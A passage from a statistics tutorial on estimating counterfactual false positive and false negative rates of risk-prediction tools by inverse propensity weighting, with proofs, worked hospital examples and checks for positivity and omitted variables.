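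Counterfactual error rates need a one-sided form of positivity. They require untreated people of every kind, whereas the average effect of a treatment on everyone requires both treated and untreated people of every kind. People who were certain to go untreated can stay in the analysis because their Y^0 is on record, and each gets a weight of 1. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* describes stroke patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke and usually cannot have clot-dissolving drugs. This is a serious problem for a study of the drugs' effect, but it would be harmless for an audit of a tool that predicts how patients do without the drugs.

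Positivity is plausible where a tool only advises and staff often disagree with it. It fails where law or policy requires treatment. Child welfare screeners have to investigate any apparent danger, so there may be no uninvestigated calls comparable to the most alarming ones.

### Checking for overlap

To check positivity, an analyst estimates each person's propensity and compares the estimates for treated and untreated people. If a range of high propensities contains many treated people but few untreated ones, positivity may not hold.

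She can also check that the weights of the untreated in each group sum to roughly the size of the whole group. In Hernán and Robins's transplant example, the weights of the seven untreated people sum to twenty, the number of people in the full sample. A total well below the group's size suggests that some kinds of people in the group have no untreated representative. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* recommends looking for extreme weights and comparing average covariates after weighting. For counterfactual error rates, the relevant comparison is between the weighted untreated and everyone in the group.

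Wastvedt and colleagues used such checks to choose between two propensity models for the COVID-19 hospital data. They preferred the one that had better overlap and whose weighted untreated patients looked more like the patient population as a whole. The similarity to the population is the stronger reason, because models that predict treatment badly tend to show more overlap.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two reasons a sample may contain no untreated people of some kind. The violation is deterministic if nobody of that kind could have gone untreated, and stochastic if somebody could have but nobody in the sample did. In their example of 246 people of four kinds, all 15 people of one kind were treated. If each of the 15 had a 1% chance of going untreated, there would still be an 86% probability that all of them were treated. The data therefore fit both explanations,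 and an analyst needs to know how people came to be treated to choose between them.

If the gap is due to chance, a larger sample may fill it, or a statistical model with the right form can estimate the missing propensity from similar kinds of people. Neither will help if people of that kind never go untreated. Zivich and colleagues also tried a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, on the example. One setting gave estimates close to those of a simple model, and another led to a division by zero, so an analyst's choice of settings can determine whether she notices the problem.

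### Whom trimming leaves out

Researchers often drop near-certain cases, a practice called trimming. Wastvedt and colleagues dropped 19 of their 3,519 patients, those with a propensity above 0.7, so that nobody counted more than about 3.3 times. Mishler and colleagues dropped about 20% of the Allegheny County calls, those with a propensity above 0.99. Both teams argue that a risk tool matters little for people whom staff would treat anyway.

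Error rates computed after trimming describe only the people who remain. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls, of which 200 are nearly certain to lead to an investigation. Without an investigation, 150 of those 200 families would be referred again, and the tool misses 10 of them. Among the other 800 families, 200 would be referred again, and the tool misses 80. The cFNR is 90 out of 350, or 26%, for all calls, but 80 out of 200, or 40%, after the nearly certain cases are trimmed. An auditor who reports 40% without mentioning the trimming makes the tool look worse than it is for the hotline as a whole.

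Mishler and colleagues found that their results changed little when they left the near-certain cases in. This is only partly reassuring, because their estimator fills in the missing outcomes of investigated families with a model fitted to uninvestigated ones, and there are few of those among the most alarming calls.

The argument for trimming is also weaker when the flag itself makes treatment nearly certain. Staff might not have treated these people without the flag, and the tool affected their treatment more than anyone else's. Trimming them removes mostly flagged people from the data, which lowers the cFPR even if the tool is no better.

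### More covariates, less overlap

Richer records make ignorability more plausible, because they are more likely to include the reasons behind a decision. They also make treatment easier to predict, so more people have a propensity close to one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* and D'Amour and colleagues both describe this tension. In Allegheny County, the records were rich enough for the researchers to defend ignorability, but their model estimated a propensity above 0.99 for about a fifth of the calls.

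D'Amour and colleagues proved that if every propensity stays a fixed distance from zero and one, the treated and untreated must become nearly identical on the average covariate as the number of covariates grows, unless the covariates are strongly correlated. They also derived a limit on how many people can remain after trimming. If the best possible rule predicts treatment with 95% accuracy, at most half of all people can have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. An audit of counterfactual error rates loses fewer people because it can keep everyone with a propensity below 0.1.

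It helps to leave out covariates that predict treatment but are unrelated to the untreated outcome. The number of free beds is a likely example, and including it moves some propensities closer to one without making ignorability more plausible. But the analyst has to be confident that the variable is unrelated to risk, since patients may get worse care on crowded days.

### When staff follow the flag

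The prediction S creates a similar tension. Mishler and colleagues say that ignorability is plausible even with few covariates if the tool "substantially drives decision making". The analyst already compares people with the same S, so if staff mostly follow the flag, unrecorded reasons have little influence on who gets treatment.

In the extreme case, staff treat everyone the tool flags and nobody else. Ignorability then holds trivially, because everyone with the same S gets the same treatment. But positivity fails for people with S = 1, because none of them go untreated. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives the example of a university that awards scholarships to every applicant above a certain test score and to nobody below it.

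The cFPR cannot be recovered in this case. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 200 patients, and the hospital transfers all 100. Of the 100 unflagged patients, 10 do badly and 90 do well. If all the flagged patients would have done badly without a transfer, the cFPR is zero. If all of them would have done well, it is 100 out of 190, or 53%. The data are compatible with both figures and many in between. The cFNR is also unknown. It could be as low as 10 out of 110, or 9%, if all the flagged patients would have done badly, and as high as 100% if none of them would have.

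People just below the cutoff probably resemble those just above it, and *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* notes that researchers can validly estimate effects near the cutoff. But a false positive rate covers everyone the tool flags, including people far above the cutoff.

The method works best when staff often follow the flag but sometimes make exceptions for reasons unrelated to the patient's risk, such as a shortage of ambulances. Where staff trust the tool, exceptions may be rare and deliberate, and the rarer they are, the more the estimate depends on why staff made them. Suppose that 60 of the 100 flagged patients would do badly without a transfer, so the true cFPR is 40 out of 130, or 31%. Doctors transfer 95 of the 100 and keep five who look well, and all five recover. Each of the five counts 20 times, so the analyst treats all 100 flagged patients as false alarms and estimates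 the cFPR as 100 out of 190, or 53%.

Mishler and colleagues add that ignorability is also plausible if the tool predicts Y^0 accurately, since unrecorded facts could then add little. This is of limited use to an auditor, who is trying to measure the tool's accuracy. She could instead apply the tool to cases from before its introduction, when staff could not have acted on the flag. This makes positivity easier to satisfy, but ignorability then depends entirely on the covariates.

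### When an assumption holds in one group and fails in another

The weighted rates remain valid when groups differ, as long as the three assumptions hold in every group. But because group membership is not random, an assumption may hold in one group and fail in another. The comparison between the two groups can then be wrong even when the rates for one of them are right.

In a hypothetical hospital, the tool flags 100 patients and leaves 100 unflagged in each of three age groups. In each group, doctors transfer 50 of the flagged patients and none of the unflagged ones, and 10 of the unflagged patients do badly. Among the young, 60 flagged patients would do badly without a transfer, and doctors choose whom to transfer at random. Among the middle-aged, 60 flagged patients would also do badly without a transfer, but doctors can tell who is in danger, and they transfer 45 of those 60 and only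 5 of the other 40. Among the old, 80 flagged patients would do badly without a transfer, and all 50 transferred patients are among them. The charts do not record the signs of danger that doctors noticed.

| Age group | True cFPR | Weighted cFPR | True cFNR | Weighted cFNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 31% | 31% | 14% | 14% |
| Middle-aged | 31% | 44% | 14% | 25% |
| Old | 18% | 31% | 11% | 14% |

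An auditor using the weighted rates finds a gap between the young and the middle-aged that does not exist, and misses a real one between the young and the old because their weighted rates are equal. In both comparisons, these rates make the tool look worse for the group whose doctors had better unrecorded information.

Ignorability may be more plausible for long-standing residents than for newcomers, because a family that has used public services for years may have a long county file, while a family that has just moved to the area has almost nothing on record. The estimated error rates will then be less reliable for any group with many newcomers.

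Positivity can also differ between groups. If staff treat one group more often, more of its members are likely to be almost certain to be treated, and a uniform trimming rule removes more of them. Suppose the 1,000 calls in the earlier example all concern one group, and a second group has no near-certain calls and a cFNR of 40%. After trimming, both groups have a rate of 40%, but across all calls the first group's rate is 26%. An auditor should therefore report how many people she dropped from each group, as well as the total.

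Consistency can also fail more for one group than another. If one hospital serves mostly one group and transfers many patients, those who stay may benefit from emptier wards, and the weighted rates for that group will be wrong.

### What the assumptions require of the attribute

None of the three assumptions requires the protected attribute, A, to be randomised or to have a causal effect. The formulas use A only to define the groups that the analyst compares.

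Treatment may depend directly on group membership. Suppose doctors transfer fewer black patients than white patients with the same covariates and the same flag. This is unequal treatment, but it does not violate ignorability as long as the doctors' choices within each group are unrelated to Y^0. The propensities, and therefore the weights, differ between the groups.

Mishler and colleagues make no assumptions about the tool's inner workings. The analyst needs to see only its predictions, so she can audit a commercial product whose formula is secret.

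Some related methods do make an assumption about the attribute. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, assume that among people with the same covariates, Y^0 is unrelated to group membership, which lets them use outcomes from large groups to estimate the error rates of small ones. The assumption would be false if, for instance, patients with identical charts went home to living conditions that differed by race and affected their recovery. In their simulations, the estimates were robust to violations of the assumption. The basic weighting method does not need it, because it calculates each group's rates from the outcomes of that group's untreated members.

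## The weighting formula, step by step

If consistency, conditional ignorability and positivity hold, an analyst can calculate cFPR and cFNR from recorded quantities alone. Wastvedt and colleagues prove this with one general proposition, and the formulas for both error rates follow from it in a few lines.

### The proposition

In the proof, E[…] is the average over the whole population. The average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the share of people who have a 1, so E[S] = P(S = 1). The indicator I(A = a) equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else.

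The proposition holds for any function f of the prediction and any function g of the untreated outcome, as long as their averages are finite:

E[f(S) g(Y^0) I(A = a)] = E[(1 − D) f(S) g(Y) I(A = a) / (1 − π(A, X, S))]

The left side contains Y^0 for everyone, so nobody can calculate it directly. The right side contains only recorded facts and the propensity score π, which can be estimated because the records show who received treatment. The factor 1 − D is 0 for treated people, which removes them from the average. For untreated people it is 1, and dividing by 1 − π counts each of them 1/(1 − π) times.

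The functions f and g are placeholders, so one proof applies to several quantities. For example, if f(S) = S and g(Y^0) = 1 − Y^0, the product on the left equals 1 for a person who belongs to group a, is flagged and would do well without treatment, and 0 for anyone else. Its average is therefore the share of such people in the population, P(S = 1, Y^0 = 0, A = a).

### The proof, line by line

Let H = f(S) g(Y^0) I(A = a), and let π stand for π(A, X, S). The proof starts from E[H], and each line equals the one before it.

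1. E[H] = E[H × P(D = 0 | A, X, S) / P(D = 0 | A, X, S)]

The fraction equals one, so the average does not change. This line uses positivity, because the fraction is undefined for people whose chance of going untreated is zero.

2. = E[H / (1 − π) × E[1 − D | A, X, S]]

This line only rewrites the fraction. The denominator is 1 − π by the definition of the propensity score. In the numerator, 1 − D is 1 for untreated people and 0 for treated people, so its average among people with the same A, X and S is their probability of being untreated.

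3. = E[H / (1 − π) × E[1 − D | Y^0, A, X, S]]

This line uses conditional ignorability. Among people with the same A, X and S, those who would do badly without treatment went untreated as often as those who would do well without it, so also conditioning on Y^0 does not change the average of 1 − D.

4. = E[E[(1 − D) H / (1 − π) | Y^0, A, X, S]]

Everyone with the same Y^0, A, X and S has the same H and π, so both can move inside the inner average as constants.

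5. = E[(1 − D) H / (1 − π)]

This is the law of total expectation. Averaging within each kind of person, and then averaging those results in proportion to how common each kind is, gives the overall average.

6. = E[(1 − D) f(S) g(Y) I(A = a) / (1 − π)]

H still contains Y^0, which the analyst can replace with Y under consistency. The two are equal for an untreated person. They may differ for a treated person, but the factor 1 − D then makes the whole term zero.

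Line 1 of the proof relies on positivity, which Wastvedt and colleagues list among their assumptions without saying where it is used. Anyone certain to receive treatment would count on the left side of the proposition but contribute nothing to the right. The weighted average would then describe only the remaining people, as it does after trimming.

Line 3 fails when staff act on facts missing from the file. In the earlier example of the middle-aged patients, a flagged patient had a 25% chance of staying if she was in danger and an 87.5% chance if she was not. The records show only the overall 50%, so the weights use that figure for every flagged patient.

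### The error rates as ratios

The false positive rate is a conditional probability, which is the probability of both things happening divided by the probability of the condition:

cFPR(a) = P(S = 1 | Y^0 = 0, A = a)

= P(S = 1, Y^0 = 0, A = a) / P(Y^0 = 0, A = a)

= E[S (1 − Y^0) I(A = a)] / E[(1 − Y^0) I(A = a)]

The last step writes each probability as the average of a product that is 0 or 1. The proposition now applies twice. On the top, f(S) = S and g(Y^0) = 1 − Y^0. On the bottom, f(S) = 1, because the prediction plays no part there, and g is the same. The result is:

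cFPR(a) = E[(1 − D) S (1 − Y) I(A = a) / (1 − π)] / E[(1 − D) (1 − Y) I(A = a) / (1 − π)]

For the false negative rate, f(S) = 1 − S on the top and 1 on the bottom, and g(Y^0) = Y^0 in both:

cFNR(a) = E[(1 − D) (1 − S) Y I(A = a) / (1 − π)] / E[(1 − D) Y I(A = a) / (1 − π)]

To compute a group's cFPR, an analyst adds up the weights of its untreated members who had good outcomes. She then adds up the weights of those among them whom the tool flagged and divides this second total by the first. To compute the cFNR, she does the same for untreated members who had bad outcomes, except that the second total covers those the tool did not flag.

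The denominator of each ratio needs weights too, because the number of group members who would do well without treatment includes treated people, whose untreated outcomes are not observed. The calculation never uses the outcomes of treated people, but it does use the propensity score, which depends on how many people of each kind were treated.

With f = g = 1, the same proposition becomes E[(1 − D) I(A = a) / (1 − π)] = P(A = a), so the weights of a group's untreated members should add up to the size of the whole group. With f = 1 and g(Y^0) = Y^0, it gives the share of the population who belong to the group and would do badly untreated. Dividing that share by P(A = a) gives the group's need rate. Counterfactual precision, the share of the group's flagged members who would do badly untreated, is E[S Y^0 I(A = a)] divided by P(S = 1, A = a). Only the numerator needs weights, because S and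 A are both recorded.

The argument also works for measures that combine the prediction and the outcome in more complicated ways, because line 4 only needs the quantity to be constant among people with the same Y^0, A, X and S. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, use such an expression for the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. They simulated data in which about half of people started a treatment, then compared how well two models predicted outcomes without it. Measured against recorded outcomes, the first model seemed better, with an error of 2.9 versus 5.5 for the second. The models' true errors without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0, and the weighted expression gave exactly these figures on average over 10,000 runs. Because the treatment model had the correct form in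 this simulation, the result confirms the formula but doesn't show how well it performs in ordinary practice.

### Why the ratio stays between 0 and 1

The numerator and denominator of cFPR are sums over the same people with the same weights, but each term in the numerator is also multiplied by S, which is 1 if the tool flagged the person and 0 if it did not. The weights are positive and the other factors are 0 or 1, so no term is negative, and the numerator must lie between 0 and the denominator. The same is true of cFNR, with 1 − S in place of S.

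The weighted error rate still falls between 0 and 1 when the analyst has only an estimate of π, even a bad one, as long as every weight is positive and she uses the same weights in the numerator and denominator. A result in that range is therefore not evidence that the weights are right.

Some other ways of writing the same rates lack this property. Mishler and colleagues replace each person's unknown Y^0 with a quantity that combines a weight and a predicted risk μ:

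φ = (1 − D) / (1 − π) × (Y − μ) + μ

For a treated person, φ is the predicted risk. For an untreated person, it can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a flagged patient had an 80% chance of a transfer and a predicted risk of 0.6. If she stays and does well, her φ is 5 × (0 − 0.6) + 0.6 = −2.4, so she counts as 3.4 good outcomes. An unflagged patient with a 20% chance of a transfer and a predicted risk of 0.1 who stays and does badly has a φ of 1.225 and counts as −0.225 good outcomes. In a sample of these two patients, the estimated cFPR would be 3.4 / (3.4 − 0.225), or 107%. With many patients such values average out, but in a small group they may not. Wastvedt and colleagues chose their ratio for cFPR to avoid this. Their result for cFNR follows the derivation by Mishler and colleagues.

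### The outcome-regression form

Mishler and colleagues identify the same two rates without any weights. Their formula uses the outcome regression, which is the risk of a bad outcome among untreated people of a given kind:

μ0(A, X, S) = E[Y | A, X, S, D = 0]

Under the three assumptions, this recorded risk is also the untreated risk of everyone of that kind. By ignorability, the treated people with the same A, X and S would have done equally well without treatment. By positivity, there are untreated people of each kind from whom to learn the risk, and by consistency their recorded outcomes are their untreated outcomes. The analyst can therefore put μ0 in place of Y^0:

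cFPR(a) = E[S (1 − μ0) I(A = a)] / E[(1 − μ0) I(A = a)]

cFNR(a) = E[(1 − S) μ0 I(A = a)] / E[μ0 I(A = a)]

These averages cover everyone in the group, treated or not. The weighted form counts each untreated person as several people, while the regression form counts each person once, with the analyst filling in the risk she would have had without treatment.

The two forms give the same rate. Among people with the same A, X and S, a share 1 − π went untreated, and a share μ0 of those untreated people had a bad outcome. The average of (1 − D) Y / (1 − π) over the whole group is therefore (1 − π) × μ0 / (1 − π), which is μ0. This is true for every combination of A, X and S, so the totals in the two forms are also equal.

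This last argument requires positivity but not ignorability or consistency. It uses only recorded quantities, so it holds even if doctors acted on unrecorded information. An analyst who computes both forms and finds that they agree therefore learns nothing about whether ignorability or consistency holds.

Boyer and colleagues used both the regression and weighting forms to estimate the squared error of a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes in people who take no statins. Their data came from 4,149 adults in a study of six American communities. The estimated error was 0.086 by regression and 0.109 by weighting. If the risks and propensities had been exact, the two estimates would have differed only by chance. The researchers took the gap as a sign that their model of treatment, their model of outcomes or both had the wrong form.

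### A worked example

This example is invented so that the true rates are known. A hospital uses a tool on two groups of patients, a and b, with 1,000 people in each. The one recorded covariate, X, is 1 if a patient has a poor oxygen reading and 0 if she has a good one. The two groups are identical in their readings, their flags and the outcomes they would have without a transfer.

| Oxygen reading (X) | Flag (S) | People | Would do badly without a transfer | Would do well without a transfer |
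|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (0) | No (0) | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| Good (0) | Yes (1) | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Poor (1) | No (0) | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Poor (1) | Yes (1) | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 340 | 660 |

Of the 660 who would do well, the tool flags 80 + 160 = 240, so the true cFPR is 240/660, or 0.364. Of the 340 who would do badly, it misses 40 + 40 = 80, so the true cFNR is 80/340, or 0.235. Each rate is the same in both groups, so the tool satisfies counterfactual equalized odds.

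The groups differ only in who gets a transfer. In group a, doctors transfer 20% of patients with a good reading and no flag, 50% of those with only a poor reading or only a flag, and 80% of those with a poor reading and a flag. In group b, they transfer 20% of patients whatever the reading or flag. Among patients with the same group, reading and flag, the doctors' choices don't depend on how a patient would do if she stayed, so ignorability holds. A transfer saves half of the patients who would otherwise do badly and harms nobody.

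In group a, doctors transfer 230 patients who would have done badly and save 115 of them, leaving 225 bad outcomes and 775 good ones in the records. The tool flagged 341 of the patients with good outcomes and did not flag 66 of those with bad ones, so the observational false positive rate is 341/775 = 0.440 and the false negative rate is 66/225 = 0.293. In group b, the transfers save 34 patients, leaving 306 bad outcomes and 694 good ones. The false positive rate is 266/694 = 0.383 and the false negative rate is 72/306 = 0.235. Group b's false negative rate is correct because the transfers removed exactly a tenth of the bad outcomes among both flagged and unflagged patients. Its false positive rate is too high because most of the rescued patients had a flag.

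If the analyst looks only at patients who stayed, she finds the right error rates in group b, where those patients are a fair sample. In group a, half of the patients stayed, and most of them had a good reading and no flag. The tool flagged 72 of the 390 who did well, a false positive rate of 0.185, and missed 52 of the 110 who did badly, a false negative rate of 0.473.

The transfer rates determine the weights. In group a, a patient with a poor reading and a flag had a 20% chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts five times.

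| X | S | Stayed in group a | Did badly | Did well | Weight | Weighted number who did badly | Weighted number who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 320 | 32 | 288 | 1.25 | 40 | 360 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 48 | 32 | 5 | 240 | 160 |

The last two columns match the true numbers for the whole group, so the weighted cFPR is 240/660 and the weighted cFNR is 80/340. In group b, every patient who stayed has the same weight, 1.25, so the weight cancels in each ratio and the rates stay at 0.364 and 0.235.

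The regression form needs only the risk among patients who stayed. In group a, that risk is 32/320 = 0.1 for the first kind of patient, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the others. Applying these risks to the whole group gives 360 + 80 + 60 + 160 = 660 patients who would do well without a transfer. Of these, 100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.4 = 240 are flagged, so the cFPR is again 0.364.

| Calculation | cFPR in a | cFPR in b | cFNR in a | cFNR in b |
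|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Recorded outcomes, everyone | 0.440 | 0.383 | 0.293 | 0.235 |
| Untreated patients only | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.473 | 0.235 |
| Weighted, or outcome regression | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The two shortcuts lead to opposite conclusions about which group gets more false alarms. Based on recorded outcomes, the tool appears to raise more in group a than in group b. Based on untreated patients, it appears to raise about half as many in group a as in group b. The weighted rates match the true rates exactly only because the example has no chance variation.

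### What happens when the weights leave something out

The propensity score in the formula depends on A, X and S. An analyst might be tempted to leave out A to keep the analysis blind to race, or to leave out S because she thinks of it as what is being tested and not as a cause of treatment.

The proof shows what goes wrong. Suppose she uses some other probability p, which depends on only two of the three variables, in place of π. The average that she calculates is E[(1 − D) H / (1 − p)]. Among people with the same Y^0, A, X and S, ignorability still makes the average of 1 − D equal to 1 − π. So her result equals:

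E[H × (1 − π) / (1 − p)]

Each person counts (1 − π)/(1 − p) times on average, but should count once. A person counts too little if her real chance of going untreated, 1 − π, was lower than the analyst assumed, 1 − p, and too much if it was higher. Using only untreated people without weights amounts to setting p to 0 for everyone.

In the example, leaving out each variable in turn gives these rates:

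| Propensity depends on | cFPR in a | cFPR in b | cFNR in a | cFNR in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X and S | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| X and S, without A | 0.236 | 0.450 | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| A and X, without S | 0.260 | 0.364 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| A and S, without X | 0.392 | 0.364 | 0.240 | 0.235 |

#### Without the protected attribute

If the analyst ignores group membership, she calculates transfer rates from the two groups pooled together. Of the 800 patients with a poor reading and a flag, doctors transferred 320 from group a and 80 from group b. That is half of the total, so each patient who stayed counts twice. The 80 who stayed in group a then represent 160 people and the 320 in group b represent 640, when each set should represent 400. Patients with poor readings account for most of the flags, so the tool appears to flag fewer people in group a and more in group b than it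 does.

The result is a gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups in each error rate, even though the tool works equally well for both. The overall error rates are still correct, at 0.364 and 0.235, because the miscounting in one group exactly offsets the miscounting in the other, so an analyst who checked only the overall rates would miss the problem.

In this example, once a patient's reading and flag are known, group membership has no bearing on how she would do if she stayed. The propensity model should still include it, because doctors treated the two groups differently and the rates are specific to each group. Leaving it out to be neutral creates the appearance of bias.

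#### Without the prediction

If the analyst leaves S out of the weights, everyone in a group with the same oxygen reading gets the same weight. In group a, doctors kept 74% of the patients with good readings, so each counts about 1.35 times. But they kept 80% of the unflagged patients and only 50% of the flagged ones. The 50 flagged patients who stayed therefore represent about 68 people instead of 100, and the 320 unflagged ones represent about 432 instead of 400. Flagged patients with poor readings also count too little, so the estimated cFPR is too low and the estimated cFNR is too high.

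In group b the flag did not affect transfers, so leaving it out does not bias the estimate. The error therefore again creates a gap between the groups, with estimated cFNRs of 0.378 and 0.235 even though both groups have the same true rates.

S has to be in the propensity model for a reason besides ignorability. Mishler and colleagues propose correcting an unfair tool by reversing some of its labels at random. For the COMPAS scores in their data, one version of the correction reverses 9% of the high-risk labels of African-American defendants and 23% of the low-risk labels of white defendants. Two defendants with identical files can then get different labels by chance.

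Suppose that a tool labels 50 of 100 defendants with the same A and X as high risk at random, that half of the defendants with each label would reoffend if released, and that judges detain 80% of those labeled high risk and 20% of the rest. The label is unrelated to Y^0, so treatment (here, detention) is also unrelated to Y^0, even without conditioning on the label. The true cFPR is 0.5. But of the 50 people released, 10 have the high-risk label and 40 do not, so weighting everyone equally gives an estimated cFPR of 0.2. If the weights depend on the label, the 10 count five times each and the 40 count 1.25 times each, and the estimate is 0.5. The cFPR depends on both S and Y^0, so leaving S out of the weights is safe only if treatment is unrelated to S and Y^0 *jointly* among people with the same A and X.

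Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call the same problem partial verification bias. A definitive test is often expensive or invasive, so doctors give it mainly to patients whose first test was positive, and the true condition of the others remains unknown. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 went on to have coronary angiography, the definitive test for narrowed arteries, and 427 of those 471 had had a positive scan. Among these 471 patients, the scan's specificity, the share of healthy patients with a negative result, was only 14%. A figure this low is expected if most healthy patients with a negative scan never had an angiography.

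The weighting correction in that field weights each verified patient by the inverse of her probability of verification, given the covariates *and the result of the first test*, which plays the same role as S. According to *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), the correction requires that verification not depend on the unknown disease status given the observed information, and that the verification model be correct.

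#### Without the covariates

Leaving out X has a smaller effect in this example. In group a, flagged patients with a good reading count 1.92 times instead of once, and flagged patients with a poor reading count 0.77 times. These errors partly cancel because both kinds of patient are flagged. The estimates are 0.392 and 0.240. The cancellation comes from the numbers chosen, since X and S have the same effect on transfers here. Without X, ignorability also fails, because patients with poor readings are both more likely to be moved and more likely to do badly.

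#### Why one common check misses the error

In the example, adding up the weights of each group's untreated members detects a missing A, because the totals are 714 in group a and 1,286 in group b when both should be 1,000. This check does not detect a missing S or a missing X, since the total is exactly 1,000 with either one missing.

Comparing the weighted patients with the whole group detects whether the weights ignore the flag or the oxygen reading. In group a, half of all patients have a flag and half have a poor oxygen reading. If the weights ignore the flag, the share of weighted patients with a flag is 38%. If they ignore the oxygen reading, the share with a poor reading is also 38%. The comparison should therefore include the flag as well as the covariates.

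### When the prediction is redundant

Coston and colleagues use a propensity score that depends only on X, which may include the protected attribute. This is consistent with the formula above because their prediction is a function of X. If the tool applies a fixed rule and all its inputs are in A and X, then people with the same A and X always have the same S, so π(A, X, S) = π(A, X).

Researchers who build the tool themselves are usually in this position. Coston and colleagues trained their models on the same hotline records that they used to explain the workers' decisions. Boyer and colleagues go further and let the model and the analyst use different covariates. The model may use only a few measurements that are easy to obtain in a clinic, while the analyst uses a much longer list, which includes those few, to account for who received treatment. The prediction therefore adds no information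 to the longer list.

Auditors of tools already on the market are often not in this position. Mishler and colleagues note that the covariates may or may not overlap with the tool's inputs. The COVID-19 model in the hospital study used demographic variables, but the audit grouped age into only two bands. If the model used a patient's exact age, a 56-year-old and an 85-year-old with the same A and X could have different flags, because the flag would depend on information missing from A and X.

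S can also be redundant in the true propensity but still needed in a particular model of it. If doctors react to a flag, the chance of a transfer jumps at the cutoff. A simple model in which the chance rises smoothly with age and illness cannot reproduce the jump, even if it contains every input of the tool. Including S as a variable allows for the jump with little added complexity.

### Why it matters once the tool is in use

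An auditor who applies a tool to records from before its introduction can leave S out if A and X account for everything that affected both the doctors' choices and either the patient's risk or her flag. This condition may fail if doctors reacted to a test result that the tool uses but the records omit. Flagged patients would then have received more treatment than unflagged ones before anybody saw a flag, and including S would correct for part of the difference.

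Once the tool is introduced, its flag is meant to change who gets treatment. Mishler and colleagues and Wastvedt and colleagues both simulate this by training a tool on data in which decisions do not depend on S, then generating new data in which they do. In the new data, S directly affects treatment, and for any useful tool it is also related to Y^0. Omitting S leads to the kind of error seen in group a.

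*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a tool's recommendation and that patients do not always get the treatment a clinician intended. It also distinguishes hospitals that record whether a clinician used the model from those that do not. The weighting formula does not require the analyst to separate these steps, because the propensity score is the overall chance that a patient with a given A, X and S received treatment. Suppose that half of the doctors open the score and transfer 80% of flagged patients, while the other half never open it and transfer 20%. A flagged patient's propensity is 50%, and a weight of two is correct, provided that patients whose doctors opened the score were at no more risk than the others. If doctors open the score mainly for patients who worry them, their worry is an unrecorded reason for treatment,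 and ignorability fails. A record of which doctors opened the score would then be a valuable covariate.

Staff may also see the risk score, not just the flag. If a screen shows a risk of 0.16 for one patient and 0.70 for another, doctors will probably treat the second more often, though both are above the cutoff of 0.15. Two patients with S = 1 then differ in both their chance of treatment and their risk. Including the score in the covariates X solves this, and makes S redundant because the score determines the flag. It also makes the same weights valid at every cutoff, which helps when more than one cutoff is of interest and the analysis is repeated at each, as Wastvedt and colleagues suggest. Weights that use the flag doctors saw instead of the score are valid at the cutoff in use but may be wrong at others.

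It is also easy to leave the prediction S out of part of the regression form. In a supplement, Wastvedt and colleagues derive a regression version of their rates as an alternative to weighting. The numerator of each ratio uses the risk among untreated people with the same A, X and S, but the denominator uses the risk among untreated people with the same A and X only. Omitting S from the denominator requires treatment to be unrelated to Y^0 given A and X alone, which their stated assumption does not guarantee. In group a of the example, this version gives a cFPR of 0.352 and a cFNR of 0.251, where the true values are 0.364 and 0.235. Their simulations could not have revealed the difference, because the simulated tool used only the recorded covariates, in some scenarios together with the protected attributes, so its prediction was redundant given A and X. The formula of Mishler and colleagues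 avoids the problem by keeping S in both the numerator and the denominator, and the weighted ratio does not have the problem either.

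## Estimating the weights and the rates from a finite sample

The weighting formula uses the true propensity score, which is known only in a randomised trial. Otherwise, an analyst with a few thousand records has to estimate each person's chance of treatment from the same data she then weights. Her error rates can therefore be wrong even when consistency, ignorability and positivity all hold, because her treatment model may have the wrong form or her sample may happen to include too few untreated people with certain characteristics.

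### The procedure

Write π̂ for the estimated propensity. An audit by weighting has five steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts treatment from A, X and S, using both treated and untreated people.
2. Compute π̂ for everyone and compare its range among the treated and the untreated.
3. Give each untreated person the weight w = 1/(1 − π̂).
4. Check, within each group, that the weighted untreated people resemble the whole group in their covariates and flags.
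5. Take the ratio for each error rate.

The ratios are the same as in the weighting formula, except that sums over the group's untreated members replace the averages. If the analyst finds a mismatch in step 4, she changes the model and starts again. She should settle on a model before she computes any error rates, because otherwise she may stop adjusting it when the gap between groups happens to match what she expected.

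For the COVID-19 hospital data, Wastvedt and colleagues left out any covariate that was missing for more than two thirds of patients and filled the remaining gaps with predictions from a random forest. The laboratory results and vital signs date from the 48 hours after a patient reached the emergency department. If some transfers happened within that time, some readings came after the decision they were meant to explain. The team compared two models of transfer, a random forest and a generalized linear model (the family that includes logistic regression), and chose the generalized linear model for its overlap and balance.

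### Logistic regression and its form

Logistic regression assumes that each variable shifts the logarithm of the odds of treatment by a fixed amount:

log(π / (1 − π)) = b0 + b1 × A + b2 × X + b3 × S

A propensity model with one coefficient per variable has few numbers to estimate, so it is fairly stable in small samples. But its formula can be wrong even when it includes every relevant variable. For example, if doctors transfer patients whose blood pressure is very low or very high, a single coefficient for blood pressure cannot describe their behaviour.

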